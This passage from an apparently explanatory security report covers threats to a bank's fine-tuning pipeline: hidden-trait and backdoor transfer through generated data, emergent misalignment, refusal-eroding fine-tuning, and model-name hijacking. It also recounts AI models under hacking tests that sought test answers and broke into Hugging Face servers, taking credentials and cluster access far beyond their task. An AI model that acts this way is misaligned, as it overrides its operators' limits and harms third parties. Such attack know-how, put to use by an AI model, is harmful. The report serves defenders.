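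The bank could easily create these conditions. Its contractor might use another model fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-weight base to tidy the 20,000 answers, or the bank might use version 2 of its assistant to draft the training data for version 3. Suppose version 2 has acquired an unwanted trait and the engineers start again from the untouched base. If version 2 generates the new training data, the trait may return even if they delete every example that shows it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on agent tasks can pass from teacher to student in this way, although the results were sensitive to the exact setup.

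So the bank needs to know which model wrote or edited each example, including its version and base model. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking this and testing the generating model directly for unwanted traits, which is easier than looking for traces in its output. A generator with an unrelated base model should be safer if the danger is accidental.

The training settings belong in the same record. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models, without a teacher, on numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They changed the models' favourite animal by choosing which numbers the training would ignore. The result is preliminary, but a reviewer given the dataset without the list of ignored numbers would have had nothing to find.

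### A deliberate attack that crosses between models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned hidden traits into an attack that works even when the teacher and student models don't share a base model. Their teacher, Google's Gemma-3-12B, answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. The researchers told it to be brief and to feel warmly about a target such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target, or in which a judge model detected any favourable feeling in three readings. In one surviving example, the user asks for 15 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit and the answer is "59°".

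Student models from other model families still learned the sentiment. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite leader, country or religion. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack and target | Every answer reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
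| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge in the middle column was told the target, the method and which model had generated the examples, information no real defender would have. Neither it nor a filter based on word frequencies caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. Both caught every example of a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word, so they weren't weak filters. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences in all, and none reliably stopped the attack. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they didn't run a formal test with human reviewers.

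The theorem about shared starting weights can't explain this result. The researchers suspect that models from different companies learn similar associations between wording styles and subjects, but haven't identified the features responsible.

Unlike with the triggered backdoors, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. 2,000 poisoned answers among 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 among 6,000. Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned data. A labeller who rewrites 1% of the answers is therefore a much smaller threat than a contractor who generates all of them, which should reassure the bank a little.

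Asking the finished model simple questions about its favourite things worked better than any filter. A judge model flagged something odd in 100% of these tests on the pro-Reagan models, but also in 30% of tests on an untouched model. The questions were much less effective when the researchers tied the sentiment to a trigger.

Defences that act during or after training also have limits. Liminal training penalises a student for straying from its starting model early in training. It suppressed traits in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Consensus decoding combines models trained on several datasets for the same task, so a company with a single dataset can't use it. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), it stops a trait present in only a few of the models from being expressed,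 but doesn't change what each model learns.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

Unlike the number experiments, whose examples had no visible fault, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used examples with a real fault and found that the damage spread far beyond it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it praised AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never answered this way. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

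A control dataset kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class. The misalignment practically vanished, so the code alone can't have caused it. A likely explanation is that training strengthened whichever character fitted the examples, and that giving someone flawed code without warning them fits a malicious character, while supplying it on request for a lesson doesn't.

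A code scanner or a programmer with security training would have found many of these vulnerabilities. The programmer would probably have attributed them to poor workmanship, with no reason to expect the model to start recommending violence. A reviewer who read only the answers couldn't have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one, since the answers were the same in both.

The fault can also be in ordinary advice rather than code. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) reused about 6,000 examples of subtly dangerous advice on extreme sports, such as skipping most of the training before a skydive. Earlier researchers had found that these examples caused mild misalignment of the same kind. Breezy, overconfident answers about disputed payments might conceivably do the same to the bank's assistant, though nobody in these studies tested that.

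Cho and colleagues used the sports advice to build a teacher that would accept prejudiced instructions. They told it to assume a stereotype, had it write stories and code, and deleted any output that referred to the stereotyped group. After training on the stories, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score against Muslims rose by 46 points on a benchmark where "unknown" is the only correct answer. Across four stereotypes, the average rise was 25 points for stories and 16 for code. These are peak values during training. The main comparison is with the original model, not with one tuned on neutral stories, so fine-tuning in general may account for part of the rise. Cho and colleagues also propose a screening score that detects some of the contaminated data.

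The teaching control suggests that explaining the fault in the prompt could be a remedy, because the model then has less to learn about its own character. Inoculation prompting takes a similar approach, adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to each training example and leaving it out at deployment. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* notes that the tuner has to know which trait to name. This is feasible for code with known vulnerabilities, but not for a contractor's secret preference.

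A gentler training schedule seems less promising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several on one narrow dataset and found no clear case where the model learned the task equally well with less misalignment. The misalignment varied a lot from question to question, and the original model's internal activations on a question partly predicted how misaligned the tuned model's answer would be. A short list of test questions could therefore miss the affected subjects.

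### Helpful answers that weaken refusals

The bank's most likely problem can arise without an attacker or a fault in the data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over Alpaca and over Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies rated 5.

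| Model | Tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

A reviewer would have seen everyday requests with useful replies. The tuning may have made the models forget some of their earlier safety training, or the constant practice in complying may have worked against that training. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. The loss also varied by category, and fraud was among the worst affected in every case, which would be a problem for a bank's assistant.

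Qi and colleagues also showed that an attacker would need very little data. They wrote ten conversations in which the model calls itself an absolutely obedient agent and carries out harmless instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on these for ten passes raised its harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3%. Neither the moderation tools they tried nor their GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten. A careful human reviewer might well have questioned the word "obedient", but would have found no harmful requests or answers.

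Those models are old now, and Li and colleagues found that attacks which edit a model's weights directly have much less effect on recent open models. Models can still lose their refusals, however. In the same 2026 tests, training on purely harmless examples could compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. The size of the problem and how well any defence worked depended on the model, so the bank can't apply a rate measured on someone else's base model to its own.

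Van der Weijden and colleagues found a narrower case in their number experiments. Qwen normally declined 20–25% of questions about its favourite politician. It declined fewer after training on numbers from a teacher with a favourite, while training on neutral numbers made little difference.

Mixing refusals into the tuning data reduces the damage. When Qi and colleagues added 250 examples of harmful requests with safe replies to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more soon stopped helping, and the rate stayed well above the original 5.5%.

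Testing the model can detect this change even though reviewing the data can't. For Llama-2 tuned on Alpaca, the rates on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests correspond to one fully harmful reply before tuning and 53 after. The bank can run the same requests through the base model and each new adapter, and refuse to release any adapter that does noticeably worse. This test won't catch a change that someone has hidden behind a trigger.

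## Break-ins and sabotage where data is processed and models are trained

The attacks on training data described so far all relied on what the model learned. An attacker can also use a dataset to compromise the computer that opens it, before training begins. With control of that computer, the attacker may then be able to change data, code or weights that the bank has already reviewed.

Intruders broke into Hugging Face this way in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, were involved. The models were looking for the answers to the test and had little reason to alter anyone's model. That they apparently didn't alter any is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't have.

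### A dataset that took over the machine reading it

Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets automatically, for example to show the first few rows. The uploader supplies a configuration file that specifies where the data is. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to two flaws in how its servers handled datasets.

One flaw involved HDF5, a file format for large collections of numbers. The HDF Group explained in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026) that an HDF5 file can point to data in another file instead of containing it. The intruders uploaded files that pointed to three places on Hugging Face's server. One held the settings the server's program had received at startup, and the other two held its source code. The server read all three and returned their contents as if they were rows of a dataset. No outside code had run, but the settings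 included cloud keys and a database password.

Hugging Face had a defence against a similar trick. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by the security company Delinea, describes a list of permitted web addresses that had blocked an earlier attempt to fetch credentials over the network. The list didn't apply to files on the server itself.

The other flaw let the intruders run code. One type of configuration specifies where a piece of data starts inside a larger file. This should be a number, but the server also accepted a template in Jinja2, the language that chat templates use, and a template can contain instructions. The intruders' template ran Python code of their choice. OpenAI later reported that its models had run code on 41 of these servers.

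Hugging Face first described both flaws as ways to run code, but corrected this eleven days later in a longer timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The correction is useful to other companies because it means that a flaw that only allowed reading files was enough to expose the first credentials.

The bank's own scripts face the same kind of risk because they open files from a labelling contractor. Reading all 20,000 conversations wouldn't reveal an attack in the file format or the configuration. Converting incoming files to plain text on a separate machine with no credentials or network connection is safer.

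### From one server to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its servers in clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Each program in a cluster usually gets a token, a piece of text that proves its identity. The intruders read the token on the server they had taken over, then obtained the cloud credentials of the machine that server ran on. They could then use these credentials to pose as that machine and request new tokens for a storage program with wider rights.

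The intruders read a single stored record that contained 136 keys. One key let them add their own devices to Hugging Face's private network. Another belonged to a service that manages access to the clusters. Hugging Face had given this service one shared credential with full administrator rights, so the intruders became administrators of one cluster and, within a second, of another. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one server to having administrator rights across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

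Delinea counts twelve steps in this chain, ten of which consisted of reading something. The intruders never had to defeat a login check, because each credential they found was valid. Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts, but according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, these didn't get a high enough priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. Much of the attack took place over a weekend.

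### What the credentials could have changed

The intruders got far more access than they needed to copy test answers. The table combines OpenAI's own report with Hugging Face's findings, as Delinea and noze relay them.

| Access | What it could have changed | What the investigations found |
|---|---|---|
| Password for the dataset service's database | Records in that database | Reads, but no writes in the audit log |
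| Write access to source code | Software that Hugging Face runs or publishes | Changes to one private repository, none of them merged |
| Administrator rights on clusters | Programs running on those clusters | Published container images matched their expected digests |
| Key for signing identity tokens | Whatever a forged identity had permission to edit | Forged tokens that read private data |

Hugging Face described its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) as "verified clean". It could compare these with their expected digests. For public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), it reported only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". This weaker claim depends on how complete the logs are and how well the investigators searched them.

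The accounts of what happened to the source code don't quite agree. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reported that its models had modified a private repository, proposed the change for merging and set off an automated build that contacted an outside address. The change was not merged or released. Hugging Face may have meant that no unauthorised change remained, but the bank would want to know about the temporary one too, since an automated build often has access to further credentials. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that someone may have had write access even if no unauthorised package shipped.

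The reports also differ on how the forged tokens were used. Delinea relays Hugging Face's finding that they were used only to read the intruders' own private datasets, while OpenAI describes one being used to download a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Both accounts involve reading data, so the difference doesn't undermine the finding about tampering, but it suggests that the victim's logs didn't show everything.

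On the published evidence, then, the intruders stole data, credentials and computing time and altered no public model. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary, in which the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to hold test challenges and solutions. I̶t̶

### What a user could check alone

A user who had kept digests could check the public files without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Suppose the bank downloaded its base model in May and recorded the commit and the SHA-256 digest of every file. In late July it could download the same commit again and compare the digests. Hashing 16 gigabytes takes about half a minute at 500 megabytes per second. If the digests match, the public files are the same ones the bank downloaded in May.

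The copy that the bank already had was safe anyway. The danger was greater for companies whose servers download a model by name each time they start. A company that first downloaded a model between 11 and 13 July would also have had no earlier digest to compare with the file's. It could ask for one from the publisher or from someone who had downloaded the model in June. The digest on the model's page would be weaker evidence, since the same company supplies both the digest and the file.

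OpenAI's models also found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, an exposure that didn't depend on flaws in Hugging Face's servers. All 14 were for accounts with write access, so anyone who found them could have uploaded new versions of those users' models, and the uploads would have looked legitimate. If the bank publishes adapters on Hugging Face, it should compare the published copies with its own digests too, and check recent commits for any that its engineers didn't make.

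### An insider at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, in a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The intern already had access, whereas the intruders at Hugging Face had to steal theirs. ByteDance had dismissed him that August. According to TechNode (2024), the company also claimed that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources, and that official projects and other business were unaffected.

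Fortune (2024) described rumours on social media that put the damage at up to $10 million, and others claimed the attack had affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to Bloomberg, which had read a ruling in the case, the court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg report. The award for breach of contract doesn't settle what he did to the code, which the two sides still dispute.

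The former intern, Tian Keyu, said on a podcast that month that he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs. He said he did this about five times in ten days, because that intern was stopping other people's jobs. He denied poisoning anything. Former colleagues replied with a long report, which five people signed with their real names. According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), the report alleges that the sabotage ran from March 2024 until the end of July and affected two projects. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) stresses that the report is one side's account and that Tian had not publicly answered its technical details.

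The earliest alleged target was an image generator that used a separate model, T5, to process text. iFeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) reports that its training kept going wrong until the project's author downloaded T5 again from Hugging Face. The colleagues say they later found that someone had altered the T5 weights in a shared folder. If they are right, the sabotage changed a model's weights and wasted computing time. Comparing the shared file's digest with that of the public file would then have revealed the change within minutes.

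### Telling sabotage from a failed experiment

Researchers expect many of their training runs to fail. A new method may not work, a setting may be wrong, or one of hundreds of machines may break. Teams often have no earlier successful run to compare with, so when they see bad results, they usually look for their own mistake first.

The alleged methods would have made that search very hard. Each training step normally changes the weights $w$ by

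$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The minus sign makes the error shrink. The colleagues say they found code that moved the weights in the direction of greater error, and code that doubled the size of each step while the logs showed normal values. An engineer who read the logs would see a sensible learning rate and a model that learned badly, which is also what a poor idea looks like.

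They also describe code that occasionally made a machine skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job. This would be hard to find. For example, if each machine skips one synchronisation in 100,000, a job on 100 machines has a 63% chance of freezing within 1,000 steps. A test on two machines has only a 2% chance of freezing over the same number of steps, so the engineers would probably conclude that the code was fine and the hardware unreliable.

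Engineers usually investigate such a fault by repeating the run exactly. Training software shuffles the data in an order set by a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same order. According to the report, the saboteur replaced the seed with the current time, so the order differed in every run and the engineers couldn't reproduce the fault.

A simple check would still catch a reversed or doubled step. An engineer can run a single training step on the suspect machine and on a freshly installed one, using the same small, unshuffled batch of data, optimizer settings and saved state, and compare how the weights changed. Rounding will cause tiny differences even between two uncompromised machines, but it won't double or reverse the step. The engineer should repeat the test if the fault might occur only sometimes.

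Sabotage meant to make a project fail leaves bad results behind, but someone with the same access could instead plant a backdoor in a run that looks normal. In the credential-stealing experiments described earlier, the training loss was almost no guide to how well the backdoor worked.

### Training clusters open to the internet

Attackers can sometimes break into training systems over the internet, without exploiting a flaw in a dataset or working at the company. Ray, a widely used open-source program, spreads computing work such as training across many machines. Some companies leave its control page open to the internet, where anyone can submit a job without logging in. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) calls this a "known, yet disputed" flaw. Ray's developers have argued that users should keep clusters on a closed network.

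Criminals have exploited an unpatched flaw in Ray at least twice on a large scale. The first wave ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*. In the second, which Lumelsky and Elbaz found in November 2025, the attackers used each captured cluster to attack others. They also used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, steal data and flood outside websites with traffic, according to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025).

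Those are thefts of data and computing power, not evidence that anyone altered a model. But an intruder who can submit a job can run any program with that job's rights. If the bank's jobs can overwrite its adapters or tuning dataset, the intruder's jobs can too. After such an attack, the bank should compare its stored files with digests from before the break-in, even if the only obvious damage is a large electricity bill.

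### Compromised training libraries

An attacker who changes a popular training library can reach many companies at once. Hugging Face publishes several such libraries, including the PEFT software that the bank uses for its adapter, so write access to Hugging Face's source code was potentially more dangerous than access to any one dataset. The company's check of its published packages suggests that the July 2026 intruders didn't tamper with the libraries.

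Researchers had shown a similar route into PyTorch, the library on which much AI training runs, in a January 2024 report. Willison explains that they began by correcting a typo. Once the project accepted the correction, it treated them as contributors, and their later proposals could start automated builds without approval. They used this to take credentials from the build machines. They reported the problem and did not release anything malicious.

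GitHub (2026) described recent attacks in which criminals used related methods. They used stolen credentials to add malicious build instructions to software projects, then stole more credentials from the builds. In July 2026, GitHub began holding suspicious builds in public repositories until someone with write access approves them in a logged-in web session. A stolen access token alone can therefore no longer start a build that GitHub has flagged.

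A library can also be dangerous even if no one has tampered with it. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a Hugging Face image-generation library that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The library would have passed a digest check because the flaws were in the genuine release.

The bank can record the version and digest of every package its training job needs and have Python's installer, pip, reject anything else. This protects the bank if somebody later replaces a release, but not if the release was already malicious when the bank recorded it. It also doesn't detect changes made after installation. Tian's former colleagues allege that scripts replaced PyTorch files on the training machines and then restored the old modification times and permissions. Checking the dates would have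 missed such changes, but comparing each file's current digest with its original one would have revealed them.

### Access rights and logs

The bank could prevent much of this by giving each training job only the rights it needs. The job should be able to read the base model, the approved dataset and the installed libraries, and write only to its own output folder. Its credential should expire when the job ends. An engineer or intern could then ruin their own run, but not a colleague's libraries or the shared base model. A service that opens uploaded files should have no credentials for training or the model registry.

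For each training run, the bank should log who started it and the digests of all its inputs and of the resulting adapter. Attested training, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it ran, can make this record harder to fake. The bank should also log attempts to use other people's access. Elastic, a security software company, recommends watching for data-processing programs that start a command line, collect credentials or contact unfamiliar addresses, and for unusual requests to read a cluster's stored secrets.

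The people who run the training machines shouldn't be able to edit these logs. Hugging Face could rule out writes to its dataset database because it had an audit log for the whole period. It also needed the full content of the intruders' traffic, much of which they had encoded. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

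## Model names that a stranger can take over

The intruders at Hugging Face would have needed write access to a publisher's files to replace its model. A stranger with a free account can sometimes get the same result by registering a name that the publisher has given up. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this worked against cloud services run by Google and Microsoft. The team called the technique model namespace reuse.

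### How a name becomes free

Every model on Hugging Face has a two-part name, `Author/ModelName`. The author is a user or an organisation, and no two authors can have the same name at once. To use Translator_v1 from the organisation AIOrg, an engineer writes `AIOrg/Translator_v1` in a program, and Hugging Face's software downloads whichever model that name points to at the time.

When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register its name. Unit 42 gives the invented example of DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. DentalAI deletes its account, which also removes the model. A stranger then registers a new organisation called DentalAI and uploads a harmful model called toothfAIry. Every program that still downloads `DentalAI/toothfAIry` now receives the stranger's files.

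A name can also become available after a company changes hands. Suppose Dentalligence buys DentalAI and transfers its model to the Dentalligence account. Hugging Face redirects requests for `DentalAI/toothfAIry` to `Dentalligence/toothfAIry`, so existing programs keep working. The administrators then delete the DentalAI account, which seems no longer needed. The redirect keeps working until a stranger registers DentalAI and creates a model called toothfAIry there. Requests for the old name then go to the stranger's model, because an existing model takes priority over a redirect.

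Users are much less likely to notice a takeover if the model was transferred than if it was deleted. After a deletion, the server returns status code 404 (not found) and the download fails, so somebody has to find out why. After a transfer, the server returns 307, which redirects the software to the new address, and the download succeeds. Users have no outage and no reason to edit their code. When a stranger takes the old name, the download still succeeds, but from the wrong account. A company that logs redirects could spot the danger before the takeover, but the redirects stop once the stranger has the name.

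Renaming an account used to have the same effect. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes how its researchers renamed a test account and found the old name free to register. To find real cases, they collected model names from the Wayback Machine's old copies of Hugging Face's website and checked which ones now redirected. They found tens of vulnerable accounts, including ai-forever, formerly sberbank-ai, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. The researchers were able to take over the sberbank-ai name.

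### Access to Google and Microsoft endpoints

Unit 42 tested whether large cloud companies protect their customers from this. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps from a catalogue called Model Garden. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Unit 42 found several models with this mark whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face.

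The researchers registered one of the missing author names and uploaded a model with the expected name. The model contained a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and waits for commands. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the environment that served it, a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. Because the container runs the customer's model, an attacker there could probably read users' messages and change the replies.

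The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where Unit 42's researchers gained the endpoint's permissions. They describe this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. An attacker's further access would depend on how broadly the customer had set those permissions. The researchers removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

In these tests, the researchers ran code but didn't try to plant a behaviour in a model's weights. A stranger could instead upload a working model with a backdoor, which would be harder to notice than a reverse shell. Users also don't fully control whether a downloaded model can run code. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports a flaw that let a model run code even when the user had switched that option off.

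Unit 42 also searched GitHub for programs that download Hugging Face models, extracted the model names and checked whether each author's name was available. It found thousands of vulnerable projects, including some popular ones, but did not publish an exact count. Some used a vulnerable name as the default, so a user who never chose a model would download the model with that name.

Registries also reuse model names from other registries. Kaggle, Google's data science site, offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face, and Unit 42 found several vulnerable ones among them. Microsoft advertises more than ten thousand Hugging Face models to Azure developers. The bank could therefore receive a stranger's model from a cloud catalogue without visiting Hugging Face.

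### What the companies have changed

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models, whose authors have gone, and blocks their deployment. This closes most of the gap, but the scan would miss a model if a stranger registered the missing author's name before the next scan, and an attacker can watch for deletions too.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced a comparable fix. It has renamed the service Microsoft Foundry (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). It has also added models whose owners restrict who may download them, as vaidyas (2026) announced for the company in *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry*. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* describes security checks on selected models before release. Such a check might catch a reverse shell, but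 it wouldn't help if the service later fetched different files under the same name, as seems to have happened in Unit 42's test.

Hugging Face's known protection predates Unit 42's study, and accounts of how it worked differ. According to The Information, Hugging Face told Legit Security that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models. Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) describes a blocklist that staff added to by hand, and reports that Hugging Face declined to adopt a retirement scheme like GitHub's. The protection had not covered sberbank-ai, which Hugging Face blocked only after Legit Security's report.

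Protecting only popular names also leaves less popular models open to targeted attacks. If an attacker knows that the bank uses an obscure model with 300 downloads, that model is a better target because its name is unprotected. After talking to all three companies, Unit 42 concluded that the risk "still exists", and Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a general fix since.

### Loading by name and loading by commit

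The bank can protect itself by pinning. Suppose its program loads the base model with this line:

`from_pretrained("AIOrg/Base-8B")`

Code that loads a model by name alone requests the newest version of whatever the name leads to. Suppose a stranger takes over the account name AIOrg in September and uploads new files. A server that has been running since August still has the old model in memory, but one that starts after the takeover may download the stranger's. Customers could then get answers from two different models on the same day.

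The pinned line adds the commit that the bank tested in May (shortened here from 40 characters):

`from_pretrained("AIOrg/Base-8B", revision="9f2c...71ab")`

Hugging Face stores models as Git repositories, and Git computes a commit's identifier from the files and their history. The stranger can choose the name of his repository but can't choose the identifiers of its commits. The two lines therefore behave differently once the name changes hands:

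| State of the name | Loading by name | Loading by commit |
|---|---|---|
| The original author still has it | The newest files | The files from May |
| The author has deleted the account | Error | Error |
| The model has moved and the redirect works | The new owner's newest files | The files from May |
| A stranger has taken over the name | The stranger's files | Error |

The stranger could avoid the last error by copying the original repository with its full history, but then the bank would receive the files from May. According to Legit Security, Hugging Face officially advises pinning so that a hijacked download fails. The bank should also record each file's SHA-256 digest, because Git's identifiers traditionally rely on SHA-1, an older hash function with known weaknesses.

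A program may need more than one pin. In Unit 42's example, the tokenizer and the model load with separate commands, and each needs its own revision. The researchers also found vulnerable names in example notebooks and documentation, which engineers often copy code from. They recommend searching a company's code for every model name, including names in comments and default settings. The bank could then request each name and investigate any that returns an error or a redirect. It should replace a redirected name with the current one, as Legit Security advises, and pin that.

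### When the pinned version disappears

A pinned download fails if the commit is gone, which can happen if the author deletes the model, Hugging Face disables it, or a stranger takes over the name. An error is much better than a harmful model, but if the bank's servers download the base model each time they start, a restart at night could leave the support assistant offline.

Adapters are also at risk because the loading software finds the base model by the name in the adapter's configuration file. The bank could pin the right adapter and still apply it to a stranger's base model. The bank should explicitly load the base model from a recorded commit, then apply the adapter.

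An internal mirror, which is a copy of the model in storage that the bank controls, solves both problems. Unit 42 recommends one for sensitive or live systems. A single machine with internet access downloads the pinned commit, scans it and compares its digests with any that the publisher has released elsewhere. The bank then copies the files to its own registry and blocks its other servers from contacting Hugging Face. After that, nobody outside the bank can change what the servers load by changing a name. Ten versions of a 16-gigabyte base model take up 160 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

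The mirror must not look up updates by model name. Some companies use a storage service that fetches a model from outside when an engineer first requests it and later checks for a newer version. If the service looks models up by name, then once a stranger takes over a name, it will copy the stranger's model into the bank's trusted storage, much as the cloud catalogues did.

A mirror also keeps malicious files after the original registry has withdrawn them. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled five malicious repositories by 29 November 2026, but Ollama, another registry, still offered one of their files. KIberblick identified the file by its SHA-256 digest, without downloading the model. The bank can compare the digests in its mirror with published lists of malicious files.

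### Names that only look right

A pin or a mirror doesn't help if the bank chooses the wrong model, since both only preserve the model it chose. An attacker can encourage that mistake by registering a new name that resembles a trusted one. *TypoSmart* (2025) gives the example `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, in which q replaces both g's in "google".

Software registries have dealt with such names for years, partly by flagging names that differ slightly from those of popular packages. This works less well for models. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that small differences are normal in model names, since they indicate things such as size or version. A detector that relies on small differences will therefore miss attacks that follow the naming conventions. Checking all of Hugging Face by hand isn't realistic either, since Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware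 on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there in November 2026.

The 2023 naming study could not point to a real case of a look-alike model on Hugging Face, but there have been several since. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes one that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026. Its publisher copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that stole information from Windows computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the model showed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believed these numbers were almost certainly inflated. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine.

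In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, many of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that they together had more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, accounted for 28,412 of these and contained no working model. If the user had allowed the repository's code to run, it installed a cryptocurrency miner, and Hugging Face's automatic scans missed it.

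Pluto Security warned that not every download meant an infected server, and estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. Hugging Face deleted the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out, a copy of the main fake was still available from another account.

An attacker can also choose a name that sounds like a fine-tuned version of an existing model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which the security company JFrog found in November 2026. The repository contained a credential-stealing program but no model weights. A genuine tuner might well have used the same name, so it would not have warned an engineer. Hugging Face disabled the repository and 12 related ones on the day it appeared, and JFrog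 found no sign of real victims.

Engineers who ask an AI assistant for a model's name may get one that nobody has registered yet. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested this with software projects on GitHub, which uses two-part names as Hugging Face does. The AI models tested gave the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular projects, and some of the invented names were free for an attacker to register. Coding assistants then used wrong names in real download commands. The study did not cover Hugging Face, but engineers there face the same difficulty of remembering who published a model. The bank should copy the full name from the publisher's own website before downloading anything.

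## Malicious additions to model files whose weights are unchanged

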